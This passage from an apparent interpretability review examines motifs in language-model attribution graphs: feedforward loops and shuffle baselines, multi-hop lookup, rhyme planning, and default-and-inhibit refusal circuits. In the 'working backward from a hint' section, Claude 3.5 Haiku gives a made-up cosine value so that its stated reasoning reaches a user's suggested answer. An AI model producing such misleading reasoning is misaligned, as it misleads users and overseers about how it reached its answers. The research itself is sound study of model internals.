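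Two-way edges make the gap larger. Kenney's graph for the prompt "How do I make a bomb?" has 69 nodes and 876 edges. The table shows how many of each pattern would appear on average if the same number of edges were placed at random, ignoring layers and the number of edges at each node.

| Pattern | Forward edges only | Edges in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward loops | about 2,720 | about 1,100 |
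| Three-node cycles | 0 | about 370 |
| Pairs with a two-way edge | 0 | about 80 |

By this rough calculation, a forward-only graph wired at random would have about two and a half times as many feedforward loops as the wrong comparison predicts. A real shuffle would probably give a smaller gap, because it preserves the number of edges at each node. Token embeddings, for example, would still have no incoming edges, so they could never be part of a cycle.

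Biologists met the same problem when Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, grew artificial networks by connecting each new node preferentially to well-connected ones. Feedforward loops were always significantly more common than in the randomised versions when every edge ran from an older node to a newer one, which rules out cycles. They were significantly less common when edge directions were random, even though neither growth rule favoured or penalised them.

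The real excess in attribution graphs might survive a correct comparison, but the published z-scores can't show whether it does.

### A fairer comparison

Allowing a swap only if both new edges run forward keeps the randomised graphs free of cycles. Suppose one edge runs from layer 1 to layer 3 and another from layer 5 to layer 8. Swapping their targets would give an acceptable edge from layer 1 to layer 8, but also one from layer 5 back to layer 3, so the program should reject the swap. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission about applying neuroscience methods to language models, also recommends preserving layer order, along with graph density and the number of edges at each node.

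Randomised networks may still be an inadequate baseline. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues built a 900-node network on a grid, in which nearby nodes were more likely to connect. Feedforward loops were significantly more common in it than in 2,000 randomised versions, because the shuffle had removed the effect of distance. Alon's laboratory had reported an excess of the same motif in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Neighbouring neurons also tend to connect there, so the layout alone might explain the excess.

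Token positions could have a similar effect in attribution graphs. Only attention moves information between positions, so two features at the same position may well be more likely to share an edge. Repeated features can also cause clustering. If a transcoder represents one concept with ten features, each connected to all the later ones, those ten features contain 120 feedforward loops. Chen, Matejek and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Tools for Understanding the Motif Structure of Networks*, warn that combinatorial effects can make comparisons with randomised networks misleading. The laboratory's rule about entirely different nodes gives some protection, since ten features can supply only three loops with no node in common.

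A stricter shuffle would swap two edges only if they join the same pair of layers and the same pair of positions. But a small pruned graph might then have hardly any permitted swaps, so its randomised versions would be nearly identical to the original and the comparison could miss a real difference. Reporting the z-scores under several shuffles, from loose to strict, would show at which point an excess disappears.

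### The same shape can behave differently

Even if feedforward loops turn out to be more common than a fair shuffle predicts, researchers would still have to find out what the loops do. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, studied this problem in the bi-fan, a pattern in which two genes each regulate the same two targets. They simulated five variants with about 30 differential equations each and found no characteristic behaviour. Two of the variants had identical wiring and only positive edges, but a target needed both inputs to become active in one variant, while either input was enough in the other.

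The same thing can happen in an attribution graph, because a feature is active only if its total input exceeds a threshold. Suppose A contributes 1 to C directly, and B, which A activates, also contributes 1. C needs both inputs if its threshold is 1.5, but either one is enough if its threshold is 0.5. The graph shows the same triangle with the same weights in both cases, but suppressing B switches C off only when the threshold is 1.5.

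Some biologists think wiring determines more than this suggests. In *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, Ahnert and Fink (2016) defined function at a higher level, by the complexity of a network's dynamics and the variety of repeating cycles it can settle into, and argued that structure does determine these properties. This definition is reasonable for genes that keep regulating one another, but it offers little help with attribution graphs, which have no feedback and so can't settle into a repeating cycle. Alon's laboratory proposed that one function of the feedforward loop is to ignore a signal unless it persists. That function doesn't carry over directly either, because a feature has a single activation at each token position, so its input can't be brief or long-lasting.

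A triad census also ignores whether edges are positive or negative. In the Dallas graph, Kenney found that a "say a capital" feature promotes a later feature through an intermediate one but inhibits it directly. The census counts this incoherent loop together with the coherent loops that Lindsey and colleagues described. Biologists have begun to count signed patterns separately. *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network* (2026) reports 56 signed three-node patterns that are more common than expected by chance in the worm's nervous system, including both positive and incoherent feedforward loops. Edges in attribution graphs already have signs, so a survey could do the same with little extra work.

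### What a shared profile can show

Most of the similarity of 0.90 or more between tasks could come from the comparison itself rather than from a shared way of computing. In a profile made of Kenney's averages for feedforward loops, chains and the five impossible patterns with z-scores around −16, the impossible patterns account for about 55% of the profile's squared length. If two graphs agreed only on those five, their similarity would be about 0.55. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues had warned that comparing different networks with the same unsuitable random model can make them look alike.

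The differences between tasks are also hard to interpret. Kenney found that pruning a single graph at different thresholds gave profiles with similarities as low as 0.84, so pruning alone can change a profile more than the reported differences between task categories. Kenney also reports that z-scores differed significantly between categories for 11 of the 16 patterns. Attribution graphs have no cycles or two-way edges, so they can contain only six of the 16, including the two that leave a node unconnected. At least five of the 11 differences therefore involve patterns that no attribution graph contains, and these differences can only come from the randomised graphs.

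Correcting the shuffle wouldn't fix the profile. The z-scores of the four possible patterns would then all have the same size, but the feedforward loop's would have the opposite sign from the other three. The profile would be 0.5 for the loop and −0.5 for each of the others, or the reverse. Any two graphs with an excess of feedforward loops would therefore have a similarity of exactly 1, whatever their prompts were about.

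With a fair shuffle, an unsigned three-node profile shows only whether shortcuts are more or less common than expected by chance. If they were more common across many kinds of prompt, that would be a regularity in how the graphs are wired, though the architecture or the transcoder might still explain it. It wouldn't show that the model performs the same computation on those prompts, since the "DAG" and "Austin" triangles count equally as shortcuts. Profiles of signed or four-node patterns can differ between tasks in more ways, so finding the same profile everywhere would be more informative.

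## Identifying multi-hop lookup

Researchers had studied two-hop lookup, such as getting from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, for years before attribution graphs existed, so there is more outside evidence about it than about most candidate motifs.

### What counts as a two-hop lookup

The template needs four roles: the source, the unstated intermediate, the relation (such as "capital of") and the answer. The intermediate and the relation both have positive edges to the answer. Without the relation, the template would also fit a loose chain of associations. Features for Texas presumably make many words more likely, including "Houston", and only the relation singles out Austin.

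The causal profile for this template is:

| Intervention | Intermediate | Relation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the source | Falls | No real change | A different answer of the same kind |
| Suppress the relation | No real change | Falls | An answer of another kind |
| Suppress the intermediate | Falls | No real change | A different answer of the same kind |
| Swap the intermediate | Replaced | No real change | The answer that fits the new intermediate |

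The swap is the most informative of these tests, because only a real lookup predicts which new answer it should produce.

An unmentioned concept in the graph counts as the intermediate only if it links the source to the answer and affects the answer. When Patel and colleagues traced "The capital of the state containing Wilmington is" in Gemma-2-2B, the graph had groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey as well as for Delaware, the state in question. If any related place counted, a survey would report an intermediate in nearly every geography prompt.

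### The Dallas graph

In Lindsey and colleagues' graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku completing the Dallas prompt, two paths meet at "Austin". One goes through "Texas", and the other runs from "capital" features through a group of features that promotes saying the name of a capital. The model could instead have completed the prompt from memory if it had seen a similar sentence in training.

The graph also has the shortcut straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use the two-step route and a direct association at the same time. A survey should record how much of the source's influence passes through the intermediate. The influence matrix B, which researchers already calculate for pruning, gives one way to do this:

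mediated share = B[intermediate, source] × B[answer, intermediate] / B[answer, source]

Suppose, as a made-up example, that "Dallas" supplies 50% of the input to "Texas", and that "Austin" gets 40% of its input from "Texas" and 10% directly from "Dallas". The route through "Texas" has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the direct route has a strength of 0.1, so the mediated share is 0.2 / 0.3, or about 67%. This calculation treats each group as one node. It also ignores signs, so it can't replace an intervention.

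When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made it produce completions that weren't capitals. These changes in output are better evidence for the graph than the changes in other features, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on features before that layer match the graph by construction.

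Swapping Texas for California made the model answer "Sacramento", even though "Dallas" was still in the prompt and its direct association still favoured "Austin". At that intervention strength, the route through the intermediate concept therefore outweighed the direct association.

Features for places other than US states had to be injected more strongly, which suggests that part of the circuit for the second hop is specific to states. A general operation for finding capitals should work about as well for a country as for a state. However, the injected features may also just have had a weaker effect at the same injection strength.

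### A hundred prompts about capitals

The two-step route also appears in Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model. In their five-organisation review, Lindsey and colleagues report that the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" activated "Texas" features and then features for saying "Austin". There were again shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin.

Patel and colleagues built 100 graphs from the same model on prompts about capitals, and their labelling pipeline found the intermediate in 97 of them. They checked the other three by hand. Two had features for the intermediate that the pipeline had failed to group, and one had none after pruning. Setting the intermediate's features to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it.

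Doubling also helped on prompts the model had first answered wrongly, so some of these errors may come from an intermediate that is too weak rather than from a missing fact. A survey should record whether the motif is present separately from whether the answer is right, because leaving out wrong answers would hide weak instances.

The 97 graphs are good candidates for multi-hop lookup, but they are unconfirmed because the labelling model saw each prompt and Patel and colleagues did not swap intermediates. The groups in a graph can also depend on the unit of analysis. When Patel and colleagues rebuilt the graphs from individual neurons, the Vermont group disappeared from the graph for the Burlington prompt.

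### "Texas" and "say Texas"

Some features represent Texas, while others make the model more likely to write "Texas". Patel and colleagues grouped the two kinds separately, but their check for the intermediate accepted either, so the figure of 97 doesn't distinguish between them.

Whether the second hop works can depend on how the model represents the intermediate entity. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports teaching three models new facts while pushing the internal state for the intermediate entity towards different targets. The models combined the facts at rates of 0.62 to 0.71 when the target was the form in which the model normally reads the entity, but only 0.22 to 0.23 when it was the direction that makes the model output the entity's name.

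However, the same internal state can both promote an output and supply an intermediate value. States that predicted a name by copying it from the text also carried the readable form, and using those states as targets gave rates of 0.49 to 0.67. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, although its "4 + 5" features push it towards saying "9" by default. When the context shows that more steps follow, the same features also feed a computation that uses 9 as an intermediate value. A "say Texas" group can therefore count as the intermediate step, but only if an intervention shows that the answer depends on it.

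### A diagnosis as the intermediate

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short medical case about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom to check for, and the model suggested visual disturbances. Preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, does not appear in the prompt, but features for it were active. These features received input from the features for the patient's condition and activated features for further symptoms of preeclampsia, including visual problems.

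Suppressing the preeclampsia features switched off the features for its symptoms. The model then suggested asking about decreased appetite, which is common in disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. Features for those disorders had been active in the original graph as an alternative diagnosis. The model therefore gave the answer that follows from the next-best intermediate, much as if the researchers had swapped that intermediate in for preeclampsia.

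The second half of this computation looks like a lookup, since the diagnosis leads to one of its known symptoms. The first half is closer to weighing evidence than to retrieving a fact. Dallas is in exactly one state, whereas no single symptom in the case implies preeclampsia. Pregnancy was by far the strongest input, followed by blood pressure, and the other findings contributed more weakly. Lindsey and colleagues also don't describe a group that, like "capital" in the Dallas example, specifies the kind of answer the question calls for.

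Three further cases give mixed support. In one, neck stiffness activated features for meningitis, which led the model to ask about a rash. In another, headache features activated features for bleeding around the brain, which promoted a question about neck stiffness. Features for meningitis also became active in this case, although meningitis wasn't a likely diagnosis. Support is weakest in the third, where the model asked a man with fatigue and swollen ankles about chest pain. The features for acute coronary syndrome that promoted this answer had only weak input from his listed symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model often follows logical steps but also uses many heuristics, some less clinically sound than others.

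The preeclampsia case is best classed as a related motif, in which several pieces of evidence support an unstated intermediate that then determines the answer. If it counted as a two-hop lookup, almost any inference would. Two experiments could show that it more closely resembles the Dallas case. Replacing the preeclampsia features with the meningitis features from the rash case should make the model ask about a rash. Asking for a treatment instead of a symptom should change the answer but leave the diagnosis active.

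### When models miss the step

Early research on two-hop questions was mostly about failure. In 2023 Press and colleagues described a "compositionality gap", in which models could often recall two facts but couldn't combine them without writing out the steps. A year later Biran and colleagues showed that copying a model's internal state from a later layer into an earlier one could improve its answers. This suggests that the intermediate answer sometimes forms only after the layers that could have used it to retrieve the second fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar order in a model trained on two-hop questions, where evidence for the intermediate answer was strong by layer 5 and the second hop started around that layer.

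A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took the intermediate step, because the source and the answer may have appeared together in training. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) excludes questions where this was likely. On the remaining questions, the best models could combine the facts for 80% of those with a country as the intermediate, but for 5% of those with a year, such as which country hosted the Olympics in the year an actor was born. The 100 prompts about capitals all have a state or a country as the intermediate, so a 97% rate on them is probably weak evidence about lookups in general.

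*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often a model fails despite knowing every fact. Its counts imply that when Llama 3 8B could answer each step separately, it got 59% of two-hop questions right and 41% of three-hop and four-hop questions. The paper didn't exclude shortcuts, so the share the model answered by going through the intermediate answers may be lower.

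Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't always help a model with multi-hop lookup. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives three people's birth years and three statements, each saying that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. Most of the models tested, with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, did no better than guessing among the three years. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage.

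### How many hops fit in one pass

Newer models can manage more hops without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions such as the motto of the 35th state to join the union, with enough possible answers that guessing rarely works. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, but every model was near chance at four hops.

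Gemini 3 Pro did multi-hop lookup well only when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. Without them it scored 46% and 18%. These filler tokens carry no information about the question, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. In an attribution graph of such a prompt, the intermediate result might appear on a filler token, where a researcher who looks only at the question and the final position would miss it.

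By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could handle roughly four or five hops, against two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*. One set of questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor gave his name to a capital city's airport, and each version describes the city less directly:

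| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani tried only 24 prompts, so the number of hops is approximate. He suggests that Astra does better because it is a looped transformer, which runs its data through the same layers more than once. This would fit the explanation that older models form the intermediate too late, since a second loop returns the intermediate to the layers that hold the next fact. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports that, in a smaller looped model, information about the next entity in a chain builds up while information about the current one is still present. A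 graph of a looped model may therefore not divide into one hop per loop.

Even ordinary transformers may not work through longer chains in order. Liu and colleagues copied internal states into a separate prompt to see which entities the model could name from them. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate at layer 5.6. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention layers select among them. They did not find this reversal on two-hop questions, so the result does not count against the Dallas template. For longer chains, a survey should test whether each intermediate affects the answer, without requiring the intermediates to appear in order.

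### A reusable step or many separate associations

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) found that small models could rarely answer two-hop questions about a person unless their training text included two-hop facts about that person. Karmim and colleagues invented 100,000 people, each with a friend and an enemy, and trained models on everyone's biography. For one group only, the training text also included two-hop facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The best model answered 76% of two-hop questions about people in that group who were left out of its later question-answering training. It answered about 1% for people outside the group, although it had learned most of the individual facts. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations tied to particular people, not a reusable way of combining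 facts. If two-hop lookup were a category of the models' own, the second hop should work for many entities, including ones the models have never had to combine facts about.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports more encouraging results for larger models. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. A memorised direct link between source and answer can't explain that success, because the invented fact was new.

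The two results are compatible if success depends on how often an entity served as an intermediate in training. Karmim and colleagues kept their groups separate, so people outside the exposed group never served as intermediates in training. A real entity such as a country has probably served as one many times. This would also help explain why countries work so much better than years, and why the swap from Texas to California succeeded. The swap shows that the same second step can work for two states, but both are familiar intermediates, so it doesn't show that the step would work for an unfamiliar one.

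A prompt can convey the relation through examples instead of stating it. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes puzzles in which a model sees pairs such as "Lausanne, Bern" and has to infer that the second city is the capital of the first one's country. Accuracy was high with 20 examples, and interventions suggested that the model inferred the country before the capital. In a graph of such a puzzle, the relation would have to come from features spread over the examples rather than from the word "capital".

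Some of the mechanism may also differ between prompts with the same roles. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) traced two-hop questions in several languages to attention heads and found one pool of heads used for all the languages and separate pools for particular languages. A graph that takes attention as given would show the same edge from intermediate to answer in each language. To establish that the step is shared, a survey would need to include a check of which heads carry that edge, and cover unfamiliar intermediates as well as states and countries.

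## Identifying planning ahead

A two-hop lookup retrieves something the model needs for the next token, whereas planning ahead concerns a word that belongs later in the text. The template has four roles: a constraint (such as a rhyme to match), the plan (an early representation of the later word), the lead-in (the words before it) and the later word itself. The constraint has a positive edge to the plan, which has positive edges to the lead-in and the later word. The causal profile is:

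| Intervention | Lead-in | Later word |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the plan | Changes to suit another word | Another word that meets the constraint |
| Swap the plan | Changes to suit the new word | The new word |
| Make the same swap at a position without the plan | No real change | No real change |

### Why predicting a later word isn't enough

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. Forward planning requires a representation that causes the model to write a particular word or concept at least two tokens later. Backward planning requires the same representation to cause the model to write a context that suits that word.

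A feature can predict a later word without meeting either condition. If a model is writing out the even numbers, a simple classifier trained on its internal state could probably predict many of the later numbers, but continuing the sequence doesn't require planning. Classifiers can also pick up information that the model never uses.

Even a feature that causes the later word may fail the second condition. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so it has looked up Austin early without using it to choose the lead-in.

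A single attribution graph can't establish both conditions because it explains only one token. A graph traced back from the later word can show that an early feature contributed to it. Showing that the same feature influenced the words leading up to it requires a second graph, traced back from one of those words, or an intervention that lets the model rewrite them. A survey that takes one target token from each text can therefore only find candidates for planning.

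### The rabbit couplet

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and for the subject combining at the end of the line to favour "rabbit".

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline between the two lines. The "it" at the end of the first line activated features for the rhyme, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had written any of the second line. The candidate features had positive edges to features at the end of the second line that promote saying "rabbit".

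To test the forward condition, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, at one token position at a time. The probability of the final word changed only when they did this at the newline. Later computation must therefore use the plan from that position.

For the backward condition, the researchers built a second graph for the word "like". The same "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features and let the model rewrite the line, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line has neither "rabbit" nor a comparison, which is good evidence that the plan to end on "rabbit" had shaped the words before it.

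Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The injected word did not always fit so well, and a line about a bot became "who tried to be helpful and green".

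The 70% figure measures how often the model follows a plan researchers inserted, not how often it plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan.

An experiment that doesn't depend on the transcoder could help decide between these explanations. In the poems without planned-word features, researchers could replace the model's whole internal state at the newline with its state from a poem with a different rhyme. If the endings changed, the newline must have carried information about the ending that the transcoder missed. If they didn't, the model probably wasn't planning there.

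### Rhymes in other models

The same couplet gave a different result in a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemma completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers looked for features that promote a later word and whose suppression changes the next token, changes at least one token in between and removes the later word. No feature in the poem met all these criteria. Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where they combined with features for the rhyming sound and for compulsion (as in "had to grab"). Gemma improvised the rhyme, as Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to do.

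Larger open models mostly don't use the newline either. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) took couplets with different rhymes and swapped the model's whole internal state at the newline from one to the other. They tested three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In Gemma-3-27B, swapping at the best layer changed the ending to the other rhyme in 63% of completions. In every other model the swap had almost no effect, and the rhyme came from the last word of the first line throughout.

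Yet a classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the newline in the largest model in each of the three families. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, swapping this information did not change what they wrote. This strongly supports requiring interventions, since a survey that relied on classifiers would have reported planning at the newline in all three models.

The position of an effect also matters, because changing the very next word doesn't show planning. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, found that injecting a rhyme word in two small models worked at a single position, much as in Claude. But that position was the last one before the rhyme word, and injecting at the newline had no effect.

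*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study, reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers averaged each model's internal state over lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another, and added the difference at a single token as the model wrote the next line. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models, but adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

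Steering at the last word is weak evidence of a plan, because it may only change the rhyme the model is matching. A model that improvised its rhymes would respond the same way. Maar and colleagues therefore also tested whether the words before the rhyme suit it. They deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. For lines written under steering, the models chose the new rhyme about as often.

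Without steering, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words "bathed in a golden" suit "light" better than "sing". However, some of the effect could come from subject matter, since lines that rhyme with "night" may be about the night more often than other lines are.

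Hanna and Ameisen found much less backward planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their graphs suggest that the larger models begin the second line of a couplet with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that track the end of a line of verse cause the model to attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets in the larger models, while the 14B model normally rhymes about 60% of the time. But when the researchers steered the model towards the new rhyme and asked only for the last word, it did no better when the words before it had been written under steering than when they were the original ones.

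The two studies disagree partly because their tests differ. Maar and colleagues removed every other clue to the rhyme, so their test could detect even a slight bias in the lead-in. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and steered the model towards the new rhyme in both conditions, which could have hidden a slight bias. Most likely, many open models write lead-ins that are biased towards the rhyme, but few choose a final word and build the line around it as Claude did.

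### Planning a few words ahead

The evidence is clearer over shorter distances. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the likely answer is "accountant". The 14B model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

In the 14B model's graph, "accountant" features were active at "is" and fed features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" where they had been right. Multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely where the models had been wrong, including in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which is more common and presumably needs no planning.

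One obvious objection is that "accountant" features might promote "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by freezing all the other features, and their effect on "an" became much weaker, so most of it passes through the intermediate features for articles.

The second possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case it isn't planning a separate word. Sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1", help test this. A model is unlikely to store "is 1 dog left" as a unit, yet in the larger models, features for the number influenced the choice of verb. Models smaller than 8B mostly wrote "are", even when they could work out that one dog was left.

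Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in question answering. In all 23 models, steering at the question mark towards a different answer, such as "heart" instead of "eye", changed the relative likelihood of "a" and "an" before the noun appeared.

Results on code were mixed. Of 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B solves, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They left 36 unclassified, in many cases because suppressing a feature produced nonsense or because the later token was already in the prompt. In one planning case, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature promoting that "1" was active several tokens before the model wrote it, and suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket without specifying how to sort.

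Even the figure of 13 may be too high. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for a "2" in the formula back to a first-layer feature on the word "find", near the start of the prompt. The model's state at "find" can't depend on later words, and the kind of number apparently appears only later in the instruction. So the feature is very unlikely to represent a plan for this particular formula, although suppressing it did change the code.

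| Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit couplet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Planning of a specific word from the newline |
| Rabbit couplet | Gemma-2-2B | Improvisation |
| Other couplets | Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B | Planning of a rhyme, partly from the newline |
| Other couplets | Qwen-3 8B and 14B | Early influence on the rhyme, little sign of backward planning |
| "A" or "an" before a noun | Qwen-3 14B | Planning |
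| "A" or "an" before a noun | Qwen-3 0.6B and 1.7B | No successful planning |
| Python tasks | Gemma-2-2B | 13 planning, 11 improvisation, 36 unclassified |

Planning varies across models and tasks. Where it occurs, the same roles recur, but the components that fill them seem to differ. Hanna and Ameisen describe a common motif in which features for the planned word activate others that adjust the lead-in, but they don't think the models use one circuit for all planning. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry the rhyme contribute little to question answering. A survey would count these cases as one motif, defined by its roles, with different features and heads.

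A survey could easily miss the clearest instances of planning, because they appear when the target token is a word like "an" or "is", which the usual filters exclude. The features are also easy to overlook because they represent the planned word in general and are active in texts that involve no planning. A "rabbit" feature can be identified as a plan if it is active before the word "rabbit" appears and influences the tokens in between.

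### The "North Fork" graph

One of the two graphs that Patel and colleagues singled out from their 1,000 Wikipedia prompts shows a possible case of planning, although nobody wrote the text to test for it. Given "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", Gemma-2-2B continued with "Fork". The graph has several groups of features for rivers and streams, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When Patel and colleagues let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that the river features reflect planning.

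If this is planning, "River" is the later word and "Fork" is part of the lead-in. The river features seem to help the model choose "Fork", as the backward condition requires. But highways often follow rivers, so the features may represent only the passage's topic rather than any later word. That could still promote "Fork", since a North Fork is usually a branch of a river.

The longer continuation doesn't show whether the model planned ahead. After "North Fork of the", a river's name is an obvious way to continue, so a model that chose each word without planning would probably write one too. Sampling alone can't show that the river features at "North" cause the later "River", as the forward condition requires.

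Researchers could test the two conditions separately with two interventions. To test the backward condition, they could replace the river features at "North" with coast features and see whether the model writes "Shore" instead of "Fork". To test the forward condition, they could suppress the river features at "North" but still insert "Fork of the" into the text. If the model names a river just as often, then naming a river doesn't depend on the earlier features.

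Other results don't make planning especially likely here. Gemma-2-2B improvised the rabbit couplet, and its results on code are mixed. Ma and Rui also trained classifiers to predict later tokens in ordinary text, using other models. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing from word frequencies. "River" is fewer than eight tokens ahead, so a plan isn't ruled out, but context is the simpler explanation. The graph should count as a candidate at most, because nothing yet shows that it meets the forward condition, and context could equally well explain the evidence for the backward condition.

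### Working backward from a hint

A model can also work backward from an answer that somebody else supplies. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The model can't compute this cosine directly. In the prompt, the user reported working out the answer by hand and getting 4. In its written reasoning, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, the value that gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

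In the graph for this step, features for the suggested 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 fed a feature for dividing 4 by 5, which promoted an answer beginning with 8. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new one.

Lindsey and colleagues describe both this case and the rabbit couplet as working backward from a goal. Maar and colleagues also treat reasoning that justifies a suggested answer as planning. The comparison works well for the lead-in, because in both cases a representation of the end point determines an earlier step that makes the end point fit.

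The cases differ in where the goal comes from. Claude had to come up with "rabbit" and "habit" from only a rhyme and a subject, whereas the 4 was already in the prompt. The graph for 0.8 might look much the same if the user had asked for 4 divided by 5, which would require no planning. Only the rest of the response shows that the model was working toward 4. Nainani and colleagues' method would leave such a case unclassified, because a model that uses a number from the prompt may be reading it rather than planning to write it.

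In the hint case, the model works backward from a goal that the prompt supplies, rather than one it formed earlier. A survey should therefore record the case as a related motif, "working backward from a supplied goal", and not count it as planning ahead. Otherwise, any calculation that starts from a number in the prompt could count as planning ahead if the same number appeared again later.

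## Identifying default-and-inhibit circuits in hallucination, entity recognition and refusal

In a default-and-inhibit circuit, context alone switches a response on and specific evidence switches it off. Suppose one feature represents the default response. If the context gives it an input of c and the evidence inhibits it by k, its activation is

max(0, c − k)

Take a model that declines to answer by default. The context is any question from a user, and the evidence is the model's familiarity with the subject of the question. With c fixed at 5, the formula gives:

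| Subject of the question | k | Activation of the default |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0 | 5 |
| Partly familiar | 4 | 1 |
| Well known | 6 | 0 |

Other features push the model to answer. If that push has a strength of 2, the model declines only when the subject is unknown. When the subject is partly familiar, the default is still active but too weak to outweigh the push. Since k measures familiarity with the subject, and a model can recognise a name without being able to recall the fact in question, partial familiarity can lead to a wrong answer.

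The template needs three roles: the context, the default and the evidence. The context has a positive edge to the default, and the evidence has a negative effect on it, either directly or through a fourth role, the inhibitor. The causal profile is:

| Intervention | Default | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Activate the inhibitor on a prompt without the evidence | Falls | Some other response, possibly a wrong one |
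| Suppress the evidence or the inhibitor on a prompt with the evidence | Rises | The default response |
| Suppress the context on a prompt without the evidence | Falls | Some other response |

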